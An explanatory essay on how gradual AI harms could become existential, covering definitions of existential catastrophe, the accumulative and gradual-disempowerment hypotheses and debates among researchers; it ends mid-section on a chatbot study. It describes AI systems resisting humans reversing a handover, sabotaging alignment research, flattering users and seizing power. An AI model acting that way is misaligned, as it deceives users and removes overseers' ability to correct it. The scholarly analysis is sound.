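# When gradual societal harms from AI could become existential

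## What makes a harm existential

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed artificial intelligence as a source of existential risk for more than two decades. Most of them have had in mind a sudden event in which a very capable AI system escapes human control. Newer work considers how AI might gradually damage employment, public information, government and people's power to make their own decisions, until the accumulated damage cannot be undone.

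Researchers have mostly treated the social harms of AI and existential risk as separate subjects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) lists the harms usually called "social" or "ethical" risks, including manipulation, disinformation, discrimination, surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. She notes that writers distinguish these from existential risk by how far the damage spreads and whether society can recover from it. The Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton made this distinction in a 2023 interview with CNN. According to Kasirzadeh, he said that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that he did not think hers were "existentially serious".

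To be existential, a harm must permanently damage the prospects of humanity as a whole. Suppose that AI systems put a tenth of a country's workforce out of a job, fabricated news decides its next election, and faulty welfare software cuts thousands of families off from money they are owed. A country could suffer all of this at once and still be nowhere near an existential catastrophe. Such harms could still matter in a weaker way, by making a permanent loss of humanity's prospects more likely.

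### Serious, catastrophic, existential

A serious harm does grave damage to the people or institutions it affects, as when someone is wrongly imprisoned because of a faulty program. A catastrophic harm does equally grave damage on a very large scale. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* cites a loose definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković of a global catastrophic risk as one that could "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Societies can recover from both serious and catastrophic harms, and often have.

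*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the best-known definition of an existential risk. Such a risk threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to destroy, permanently and drastically, "its potential for desirable future development". Two of the three dimensions the paper uses to compare risks are scope and severity. Scope is the number of people at risk, and ranges from one person, through a locality and the whole globe, to nearly all future generations. Severity is how badly each person is affected, and ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and crushing, and a temporary worldwide tyranny is global and crushing. Existential risks are crushing and affect almost everyone who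 will ever live.

The third dimension, probability, affects how much attention a risk deserves but not what kind of risk it is. A recession that is 90 per cent likely is no closer to being existential than one that is 5 per cent likely.

To explain why the last step on the scale of scope matters so much, Bostrom borrows an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could have a very long history ahead of them. Most people think the opposite. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there would be 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length.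 The argument depends on the survivors being able to rebuild, because if they never could, the 99 per cent war would also destroy most of the future Parfit had in mind.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord deliberately leaves vague how much potential must be lost, but requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A catastrophe can qualify even if there is a remote chance of recovery or no immediate suffering. Ord counts an irrevocable end to technological progress, which would hold the world at its present level, and compares it with parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at once but may lose most of the life it could have had.

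### Three ways to lose the future

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Ord's *The Precipice* lists three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) keeps the first two but replaces dystopia with permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment fits the slow harms of AI better, because people can lose control of their world without it becoming miserable.

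Human extinction means that no humans remain alive. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilization. That civilization need not resemble the present one, but it must have enough of the same abilities to give people a worthwhile future. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive, perhaps in large numbers and great comfort, but lose all meaningful influence over civilization's direction and any realistic way of regaining it.

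Each of these outcomes needs its own argument, because one could happen without the others. A process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everybody, since people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Extinction could also happen without a collapse first. A disempowered population could still have full shops and working hospitals. The survivors of a collapse might govern themselves but lack the knowledge or materials to rebuild an industrial society. Two of the outcomes can also coincide, as they would if a ruling system kept a ruined population poor and powerless.

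Evidence about one kind of AI harm therefore does not always apply to another. Proof that automated systems could bring down a financial network would help in estimating the chance of collapse, but it would show very little about whether people are losing control of government, which could happen while the network ran perfectly.

### Why permanence needs its own evidence

Death tolls are a misleading measure of whether a disaster is existential. The Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust barely show on Bostrom's graph of world population over the past century. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* also points out that a transition to a lasting dystopia could involve little or no bloodshed or economic damage, whereas an unrecoverable collapse would probably involve a great many deaths.

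Duration is a better guide than mortality but still not a sufficient one, because a society could go without industry or functioning government for centuries and remain able to restore them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. They also point out that a low estimated chance of recovery is only an observer's expectation, which may be wrong about whether the harm is actually irreversible. Anyone who claims that a harm is permanent therefore has to explain why restoration would stay out of reach. Bostrom asks for the same explanation when the claim is permanent collapse, because he thinks one might expect civilization to be rebuilt eventually even after a global thermonuclear war.

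Four cases show how these criteria work.

| Case | Do people survive? | Can they rebuild? | Can they change course? | Existential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long depression | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A plague that kills a third of a continent, followed by recovery | Most do | Yes | Yes | No |
| A collapse that removes the means of rebuilding | Some do | Never | Perhaps, within their own communities | Yes: irreversible collapse |
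| A prosperous world whose people can change nothing | Yes | Nothing has collapsed | Never | Yes, if the lost influence was most of what mattered: permanent disempowerment |

The plague is modelled on the Black Death, which killed somewhere between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and between about 5 and 14 per cent of the world's population, as Ord recounts in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Its death toll is far worse than that of the prosperous world in the last row, where nobody need die early. But Europe recovered from the Black Death, so the plague is not an existential harm, unlike the prosperous world.

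The last two rows assume that a collapse "removes the means of rebuilding" and that people can "never" change course, which a real argument would have to establish. If the citizens of the prosperous world have handed every important decision to AI systems, but their courts could still order the arrangement undone and the order would take effect, they are dependent, perhaps unwisely, but not yet permanently disempowered. The depression could also move down the table if the loss of paid work stripped people of every means of pressing their claims on governments and firms, as it might under the theory of gradual disempowerment. It would then no longer be a temporary slump.

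### Raising the risk without being the catastrophe

Some harms never become permanent losses themselves but can still add to existential risk. Ord calls them existential risk factors, and explains the idea to Wiblin and colleagues by imagining a button that removes one feature of the world. That feature's contribution is the difference between the estimated total existential risk over the next century with the feature and without it.

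Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Such a war might not end humanity's prospects directly, but the threat of it makes governments build more weapons and cooperate less. Ord puts total existential risk for the century at about one in six, and guesses that removing the threat of great-power war would reduce it by about a tenth. That is about 1.7 percentage points, far more than the risk from asteroids. His rough guess for climate change is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, mainly because the strain leaves states less able to deal with other dangers. Because the factors overlap, removing one may reduce how much risk removing another would take away, so their contributions need not add up to the total.

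Disinformation, job losses and distrust of courts could be existential risk factors. For example, fabricated evidence could make it harder for rival governments to believe each other in a nuclear crisis, which would raise the chance of a war that could itself do permanent damage. But nearly everything that makes a society work worse could count as a risk factor to some degree, and Ord himself worries that the idea could spread effort across causes that people already favoured for other reasons. Anyone who calls a harm a risk factor therefore has to argue for how much it adds to existential risk.

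If a catastrophe requires two independent events, each with a one in a hundred chance, the chance of both is one in ten thousand. Ord finds it hard to get a large risk from such "double catastrophes" unless the first event makes the second much more likely. A gradual harm therefore matters most as a risk factor when it is already widespread and affects one of the larger risks. He suggests that the ordinary strain of climate change might raise the biggest risks, such as those from AI or engineered pandemics, by a tenth.

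### Does it have to happen in one event?

Ord's account makes it difficult to describe a slow catastrophe. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that is bad in total. For him, a true existential catastrophe is the decisive moment of human history, the point at which humanity failed.

Kasirzadeh objects that this leaves out a causal route. Her accumulative hypothesis holds that many smaller AI harms could weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it does not recover. If so, describing only the trigger would miss most of the explanation. Work on other global risks supports her on this point. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, distinguish a hazard from a society's vulnerability and exposure to it, and suggest that vulnerability and exposure may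 contribute most to the collapse of complex systems.

Ord's view is closer to this than the quotation suggests. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes another passage of his, on the danger of "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future" in which people hand over a growing share of power. When Ord estimates risks with delayed effects, such as climate change, he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the suffering comes later. On that reading, "decisive" describes the moment when recovery becomes impossible, however long it took to get there.

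Whether an existential catastrophe must happen at a particular moment is still disputed. A definition that requires such a moment can still hold if people fail to notice it. A harder case for the definition is that the chance of recovery could shrink steadily over decades, from likely to doubtful to negligible. Any date chosen for the catastrophe would then be arbitrary, though the outcome would be just as bad.

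The question affects how people count risks as well as how they describe them. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total into two branches:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without any such catastrophe)

Here "catastrophe" means a civilization-scale disaster. To use invented numbers, if the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, and 5 per cent of catastrophes lead to an existential outcome, then catastrophes contribute 0.5 per cent to existential risk. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that people permanently lose their influence without a catastrophe, the total existential risk is 1.5 per cent, and an analyst who looked only for catastrophes would miss two thirds of it.

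### How the choice of definition changes what counts

The discussion so far has relied heavily on the word "potential", which is hard to define precisely. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) tests several ways of making it precise, along with definitions that avoid it. Defining an existential catastrophe as premature extinction would exclude a permanent worldwide tyranny. One could instead define it by the value that the future actually loses, or by the loss of expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities).

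One of Greaves's test cases is a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but that people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing. If "potential" means the value of the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship destroys no potential, because people could still overthrow it and reach that future. It is therefore not an existential catastrophe. She takes this as a reason to reject that reading. If the measure is the value actually lost, the takeover is probably an existential catastrophe, but nobody can be sure until the regime falls or humanity ends. If the measure is expected value, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens.

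The expected-value test compares two differences:

E[V] − E[V after the event] > α × (E[V] − E[V after immediate, painless extinction])

V is the value of the future, and α is the fraction of it that must be lost for a harm to count as existential. Greaves considers both 90 and 50 per cent reasonable values for α. On an invented scale, the future is now worth 100 in expectation, extinction would reduce it to 0, and life under the dictatorship would be worth 5. A successful overthrow would restore the full 100. With a 1 per cent chance of overthrow, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95. The loss is about 94 per cent, which meets either threshold.

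In a second case, a dictatorship takes over the world, and people reasonably hope to overthrow it. AI technology has in fact made the regime permanent, but only the inner circle knows this until everyone finds out years later. If we measure an event by how much news of it should lower our expectations, the discovery is an existential catastrophe, because it destroys all hope. Greaves prefers to measure an event by what it would cause. By that measure, the catastrophe is the takeover, because the discovery does not make the regime permanent. Similarly, a slow loss of influence may become irreversible long before anyone learns that it has.

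Whether an existential harm must be permanent is a further choice. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, before things return to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could match that of extinction, even though the future after 2200 is unharmed. Bostrom and Ord would exclude this case because the damage does not last, but an expected-value definition includes it unless one adds a condition of permanence.

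Gradual harms expose a different weakness. If twenty successive transfers of power to AI systems each lowered the expected value of the future by 4 points on the same invented scale, no single transfer would come near either threshold. Together, they would remove 80 of the 100 points, which is well past the lower threshold. A definition that requires a sufficiently large event would not cover this case unless the whole series counted as one event. Another definition that Greaves considers handles the case more easily because it compares the expected value of the future at two dates, using objective chances. It gives the same result whether the fall took a day or fifty years. Greaves leans towards a different version because it is unclear which level of theory, from chemistry up to social science, should supply the chances.

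### Where values enter

Evidence cannot settle some of these classifications, because the people making them disagree about what is worth having. Bostrom says this about his own scheme. Extinction and a permanent failure to reach advanced technology can be identified from the facts alone, but whether a rich and technically advanced civilization has wasted its prospects is a value judgement.

Whether a harm is existential depends partly on whose potential is at stake. By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so descendants very unlike us could carry its potential forward. Greaves argues that even the replacement of our species by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the successors had the intelligence and capacity for feeling that make human lives matter. Kasirzadeh uses "humanity" in the ordinary sense, which she describes as a pragmatic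 choice. The three could therefore agree on the facts of a gradual handover to machines and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

The kind of influence that people must keep is equally unsettled. Sienicki and Sienicki require that people be able, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, but not that anyone supervise every action of a machine or understand all its workings. They do not settle how widely this ability must be shared. If a few hundred people had complete control of the world's AI systems and the other eight billion had none, it would be unclear whether "humanity" had lost its influence or whether most people had lost theirs to a few.

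Such judgements matter more for the prosperous world whose people can change nothing than for the other three cases. On the same invented scale, someone who cares mainly about comfort and health might value that future at 60 out of 100, a loss of 40 points, which falls short of even the 50 per cent threshold. Someone who thinks self-government is most of what makes a human future worth having might value it at 5, and would then class it with extinction. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, urges scholars to state such moral assumptions openly and to let a wider public share in the judgement.

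## Two routes from gradual harm to permanent loss

Researchers have developed two main accounts of how slow, scattered harm from AI could become permanent. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, the harms weaken society until it collapses for good. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any collapse, because AI systems take over the work that made people necessary. Neither account requires a single AI system far more capable than people (a superintelligence) to seize control.

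### A weakened society and a trigger

Kasirzadeh treats the world as a network of connected systems and concentrates on three of them: the economy, politics and the military. Her argument has six steps:

1. Many different AI systems do local damage, none of which threatens civilization on its own.
2. The damage spreads along the links between particular systems, much as the failure of one power station can overload others on the same grid.
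3. Damage from separate sources combines, and the combined effect is larger than the original harms would suggest.
4. Society loses some of its ability to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to deepen existing problems than to lead to a repair.
5. Society reaches a tipping point, a level of stress beyond which it moves quickly into a different state. A shock that it would once have absorbed now sets off one failure after another.
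6. Society collapses and never recovers.

To see how harms might combine in step 3, suppose that automated trading makes bank failures more frequent and that fabricated videos lead people to distrust official announcements. A central bank can usually stop a run by promising to cover deposits, but the promise works only if depositors believe it. A country with both problems could therefore suffer a run that neither would have caused alone.

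The trigger in step 5 can be fairly small and need not involve AI. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, it is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids, but she also allows for outside events. She compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may change the climate irreversibly.

The first five steps describe a kind of process that has happened before, in financial crises and large blackouts. Step 6 goes well beyond those cases, because banks reopened and the power came back. Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential. Someone could accept the first five steps without accepting step 6.

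Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing risk. She replies that the complexity is real and a simpler model would hide it, so governments should monitor how harms combine and look for early signs of instability. This is a reasonable case for monitoring, but it doesn't establish how close a society is to a tipping point. She leaves finding the thresholds to other work and calls for computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

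### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that large institutions mostly give people what they want, at least roughly, and ask what keeps them doing so. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They make explicit choices, such as voting and buying, and they also supply the labour and thought without which the systems could not run.
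3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward behaviour that is bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do, which would widen the gap.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can lead to a loss in the others. Wealth can buy favourable laws, for example, which then produce more wealth.
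6. If the drift continues in several systems together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. In the extreme, they may be unable to keep themselves alive.

The second claim is the most original. A city government that wants to clear a poor neighbourhood needs voters to tolerate the plan and clerks, drivers and police officers who are willing to carry it out. Their reluctance is a check on the government even if it isn't written into law. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this check because no society has ever been without it.

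None of the six claims requires a crash or a sudden leap in what AI can do. The economy could grow throughout, and each decision to replace a person with an AI system could be sensible for the firm or ministry that made it. There might therefore be no disaster to alert people to the process.

The third claim is that once institutions stop needing human workers, and that implicit check is gone, the explicit choices people make through elections, courts and property rights would lose force too. Much of the theory depends on this claim, and most objections dispute it. A reader could agree that institutions will stop needing human workers and still expect these explicit choices to hold them to human purposes.

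The two accounts differ as follows.

| | Accumulative hypothesis | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Many separate harms from AI | AI systems that replace people's labour and judgement |
| How harm spreads | Failures pass between connected systems and combine | Institutions that need people less respond to them less, and each loss of influence makes others easier |
| End state | Irreversible collapse, or extinction | Permanent disempowerment, or extinction |
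| Is a trigger needed? | Yes | No |
| What must be permanent | The inability to rebuild | The inability to regain influence |

The two processes could also combine, since people who had already lost influence over their institutions might be less able to organize a recovery from a disaster. But a fact that supports one account may count against the other. If AI systems kept every power grid and hospital running without a fault, society would be less prone to collapse, but people might be more dependent on machines.

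### Earlier versions of both ideas

The idea of a slow existential catastrophe is more than twenty years old. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a whimper, a civilization far more advanced than ours arises but then gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything people value. Kulveit and colleagues discuss this category as a forerunner of their theory.

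The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano connected the idea to machine learning in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, but measurable goals often differ from what people care about. For instance, lowering the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime. Christiano argues that as machine learning systems take over more of society, they could steer the world ever more effectively towards the wrong targets. He calls this "going out with a whimper". He also describes a "bang", in which training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and later cause sudden breakdowns.

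In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse a gradual handover. By the time they wanted to, they would have no alternative to the AI systems running the world, and those systems would be powerful enough to stop them. Nearly every actor of consequence would be an AI system that did not want to go back. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Christiano assumes that the systems would resist.

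In 2022, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen made an argument closer to the accumulative hypothesis, that current and near-term AI could be an existential risk factor. On their view, AI can make other catastrophes more likely by changing who holds power and degrading the information people rely on, even if nobody ever builds a system as capable as a human. Kasirzadeh goes further by treating the accumulated harms as a route to existential catastrophe in their own right.

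### Putting both routes into one estimate

Sienicki and Sienicki's formula adds the probability of existential outcomes that follow a civilization-scale catastrophe to the probability of those that do not. The first term is P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q), where Q is the chance that humanity avoids every existential end state after a catastrophe. The accumulative hypothesis belongs to the first term and gradual disempowerment mostly to the second.

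With the same invented numbers as before (a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a Q of 95 per cent), the first part is 0.5 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that people permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe, the total is 2.5 per cent.

On these numbers, better preparation for disasters would leave most of the risk in place. If food stores, backup power and emergency planning raised Q from 95 to 97.5 per cent, they would halve the first part of the risk but reduce the total only from 2.5 to 2.25 per cent. If the chance of disempowerment were 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the same preparations would remove about two fifths of the total. The share of the risk that preparation removes therefore depends heavily on the chance of disempowerment, which nobody knows how to measure.

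Q covers all three end states, so a society that survives and rebuilds but loses its self-government still counts as a failure. Suppose that 3 per cent of catastrophes lead to irreversible collapse, 3 per cent lead to permanent disempowerment, and none lead to extinction. Q is then 97 per cent if the two outcomes always occur together and 94 per cent if they never do. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against estimating the chance of avoiding each end state separately and multiplying the results, which would be correct only if the outcomes were independent.

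They also point out that a good policy can lower Q. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, with 8 percentage points from milder disasters, of which 1 per cent become existential, and 2 from severe disasters, of which 21 per cent do. The existential risk from catastrophes is then 0.08 plus 0.42, or 0.5 per cent. A safeguard that prevents three quarters of the milder disasters reduces this to 0.44 per cent. But Q falls from 95 to 89 per cent, because severe disasters then make up half of the remaining catastrophe risk instead of a fifth. Anyone who judged the safeguard by Q alone would wrongly conclude that it had made things worse.

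Under this formula, a gradual harm could lead to permanent loss only by making a catastrophe more likely, reducing the chance of recovery, or taking away people's influence without a catastrophe. The formula doesn't establish whether AI does any of these things, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own for the probabilities.

### Does gradual disempowerment require misaligned AI?

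An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those of the people it should serve. In the familiar takeover scenario, the system also seeks power to achieve them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that could happen without any AI system seeking power. The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that this is a separate danger, arguing in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with some people ruling over the rest.

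Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence once nobody needs their labour, but he does not see how the same thing would happen to the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. They would still own wealth and hold office. If researchers had solved alignment, these leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether their present course would ruin them. They would also be few enough to negotiate, and dealing with one another repeatedly would make cooperation easier to sustain. Davidson guesses that disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes the essay as rough notes from a couple of days' thought, so the figure deserves little weight, but the argument about leaders does not depend on it.

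Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned system does what its developer wants and settles conflicts tolerably well, he thinks gradual disempowerment could occur with aligned systems and without leaving a small group in charge. If an aligned system carries out what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection, he agrees that the theory requires misalignment. The dispute is therefore partly about definitions, but Davidson disagrees even under the first, weaker definition. He says that if systems were aligned to that standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

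The two also disagree about who controls an institution. Davidson pictures a few people directing a state or large company. Kulveit thinks the person at the top is often closer to a servant of the institution, and he expects a government's AI systems to serve the government rather than its head. His example is Britain, where officials still do many things in the king's name although he has little say in them. Davidson asks why the people in office would not notice such a change and adjust the systems' goals. He also asks why AI systems that served the state would not pursue its stated purposes, which include protecting its citizens.

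As one commenter on the essay pointed out, English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after a civil war, and Parliament's supporters drove out James II. If AI displaced human rulers in the same way, the process would look more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders elsewhere. The example of the king shows that an office can keep its ceremonies after losing its power, but not that its holder will give up that power without resisting.

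One of Kulveit's co-authors offered an argument that avoids this difficulty. A leader might knowingly accept a bargain that brings a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI system takes over and does as it pleases. If enough leaders did so, even those who cared about the distant future might have to follow to avoid falling behind. The AI systems in this scenario do what people ask. The argument works only if many leaders care little about what happens after their time and the rest cannot agree to hold back. The co-author thinks such an agreement would be hard to reach because there is often no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperation.

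Davidson's alternative, in which a few people keep control, would still be very bad for everyone else. A worldwide dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe on several of the definitions Greaves considers. Davidson also credits Kulveit and colleagues with identifying a new way for power to become concentrated, through markets and cultural change, without anyone planning a coup. He objects to the claim that even the rulers would lose power.

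### AI that is moderately misaligned

The theory is most distinctive when AI systems fall somewhere between well aligned and dangerous. Such systems persistently serve people less well than they appear to, but never plot to take power. After setting out his objections, Davidson tries to make the best case for this version.

He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI models for customers. Anyone who wants to compete has to use highly capable AI systems that deliver a little of what their owner wants and divert more than 99 per cent of the benefit to the systems' own purposes. People then adopt beliefs that excuse this, such as that AI systems are worthy successors to humanity or that the distant future doesn't matter. They also come to prefer AI products that flatter them over ones that warn them. Humanity survives, but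 nearly all the resources it might have used go to things that no human would value.

Leaders in this story have weaker reasons to intervene than they would in a takeover, because they expect to live comfortably. They may also be unable to trust one another. To confirm that a rival's AI system will keep an agreement, a country's own system would have to inspect its code and training data. The rival will not allow this, since the inspecting system might pass on what it learned. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still thought a change on this scale was unlikely.

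He also doubts that moderate misalignment would last, because people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times faster than humans. If these systems were aligned well enough to make some progress, each improvement would help with the next, and the problem might soon be solved. If they deliberately sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

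Davidson himself mentions ways misalignment might persist. Alignment could become harder as AI systems grow more capable and take on more complicated work, so that research never catches up. Companies could also know how to build honest systems but not sell them because customers prefer flattery. Kulveit's co-author expects safer systems to perform so much worse that competition keeps people from using them. Most deployed systems could then remain misaligned even if alignment had been solved.

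The remaining claim is narrower than the original. All of humanity could lose its influence to AI systems that never seek power if better alignment stays costly or unpopular for a long time and the most powerful people cannot agree to pay for it. Neither Davidson nor his critics offer evidence about how long these conditions would last.

### The dispute over survival stories

Philosophers have debated the accumulative hypothesis in a separate exchange. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne estimate the risk from AI by describing four "survival stories", or ways humanity could survive it. In the first, technical limits prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. In the second, societies ban it. In the third, powerful AI is well aligned. In the fourth, people can reliably detect and disable misaligned systems. If none of the four comes true, humanity is destroyed.

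In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to challenge this scheme. She argues that technical limits would not make humanity safe if the danger came from the widespread use of weaker systems. Even if AI never became more powerful, every government department and bank could come to depend on it, making the world more fragile.

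She also doubts that accidents would provide enough warning. Cappelen and his co-authors think a serious accident could build public support for a ban, as accidents at nuclear power stations built support for restricting nuclear power. Vredenburgh offers banking as a counterexample. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early failures did not lead to stricter rules, and by the time the weakness became visible, the whole system was exposed. She recommends testing how social systems would cope with a sudden shock, as central banks now test commercial banks.

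Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that their scheme already covers slow dangers because it looks so far ahead. If fairly weak AI systems caused human extinction over several centuries, they would not say that technical limits had saved anyone, since the systems had been powerful enough to cause extinction. This answer keeps the scheme consistent, but it means that a halt in AI progress would not be enough to show that the first survival story had come true. An estimate of that story's probability would also have to include the chance that society withstands centuries of dependence on the AI it already has, which is what Vredenburgh wanted to add.

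They also dispute her suggestion that people could survive with permanently very low well-being. They argue that if AI controlled the world, this would seem to require AI systems that intended it, and that systems competing with people for resources would have no reason to leave them even the bare minimum. Kulveit and colleagues would question whether intention is required, because in their account people can lose access to resources without any system aiming at it, but they agree that people might be left with too little to survive.

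The exchange ends with the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh argues that it is unclear what this rule implies for gradual risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 200 decisions to deploy AI adds an independent 0.05 per cent chance of disaster, and that any risk above 1 per cent counts as significant. Each decision is far below that threshold, but together they create a risk of about 9.5 per cent. The principle therefore supports caution if decision-makers apply it to all the decisions together, but not if they apply it to each one separately.

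Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a description of politics, but not as an objection to the principle. A careful decision-maker would keep a running total, which in the example passes 1 per cent at the twenty-first decision. She would also take into account that each deployment makes later ones more likely, since AI is harder to remove once a society relies on it. Their reply works if someone can estimate the running total. Vredenburgh's banking example suggests that estimating it may be the hardest part, because the total can rise for years while everything appears to work.

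### What each route requires

For the accumulative hypothesis to end in irreversible collapse, all of the following would have to be true:

- AI damages several important systems faster than people repair them.
- The damage spreads and combines more than it provokes reform.
- A trigger arrives while society is too weak to absorb it.
- The collapse reaches every region that could otherwise help the rest recover.
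- The survivors can never rebuild, for a reason that goes beyond the severity of the damage.

Gradual disempowerment has different requirements:

- People hand over most consequential work and decisions to AI systems.
- Their remaining powers to check, stop and replace those systems exist on paper but no longer work in practice.
- Votes, property and law fail to protect people whose labour nobody needs.
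- Competition or changed beliefs keep the process going after its effects become visible.
- The loss reaches the people at the top as well, or the rule of a few over everyone else counts as a loss for humanity.
- Every realistic way of regaining influence closes for good.

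## How decisions pass from people to AI systems

Gradual disempowerment starts with delegation, or letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people made before. People have long delegated decisions to one another and to machines, and most of this does no harm. Delegation threatens humanity's prospects only if people can no longer take important decisions back. How easily they could do so depends on how much they have delegated and on which staff, skills and alternatives they have kept.

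### Five stages of delegation

A bank that brings AI into its lending might pass through five stages.

| Stage | What happens at the bank | What going back would take |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system recommends, and a loan officer decides | The officer ignores the recommendation |
| Default | The recommendation takes effect unless the officer objects in writing | The bank changes a rule and gives officers more time for each case |
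| Limited authority | The system grants or refuses loans below £10,000 by itself | The bank reassigns staff and reviews past refusals |
| Wider authority | The limit rises to £500,000, and the system also sets the lending criteria | The bank hires staff and works out new criteria |
| Dependence | No bank employs or trains loan officers any more | The industry rebuilds a profession while it goes on lending |

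At the first stage, the loan officer still judges every case and so keeps the skill. At the second stage, agreeing with the system takes no work, but an officer who overrules it has to write a justification and may be blamed if the borrower defaults. The system can therefore end up deciding most cases even though an officer signs each one.

From the third stage on, no employee sees the ordinary cases, and the bank learns of mistakes only through complaints and spot checks. If these reveal few mistakes, managers have a reason to raise the limit, although a good record on small loans is weak evidence about large ones. Because the loan officers have so little to do, the bank may stop replacing those who retire, and so may enter the last stage without ever deciding to.

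Taking back the power to decide is different from undoing a decision. The bank could withdraw the system's authority over small loans in an afternoon, but that wouldn't bring back a shop that closed because the system wrongly refused it credit. A fully dependent bank could have the system reassess any particular loan, but it couldn't take back the power to decide because it couldn't run its lending without the system.

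How easily an organization can return decisions to people also depends on how many others have handed them to AI. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers can hire new ones from a competitor that still has some. If every bank has dismissed them, the skill survives only in textbooks and among retired loan officers. People could still relearn it. Going back would then be slow and expensive, but possible unless something else prevented it, such as AI systems that resisted or a society that could not survive the interruption.

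### Letting a chatbot decide

The largest study of the early stages is about individuals, who can hand over their judgement without any institution telling them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

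The study looks for three ways in which a conversation could weaken a person's hold on their own life:

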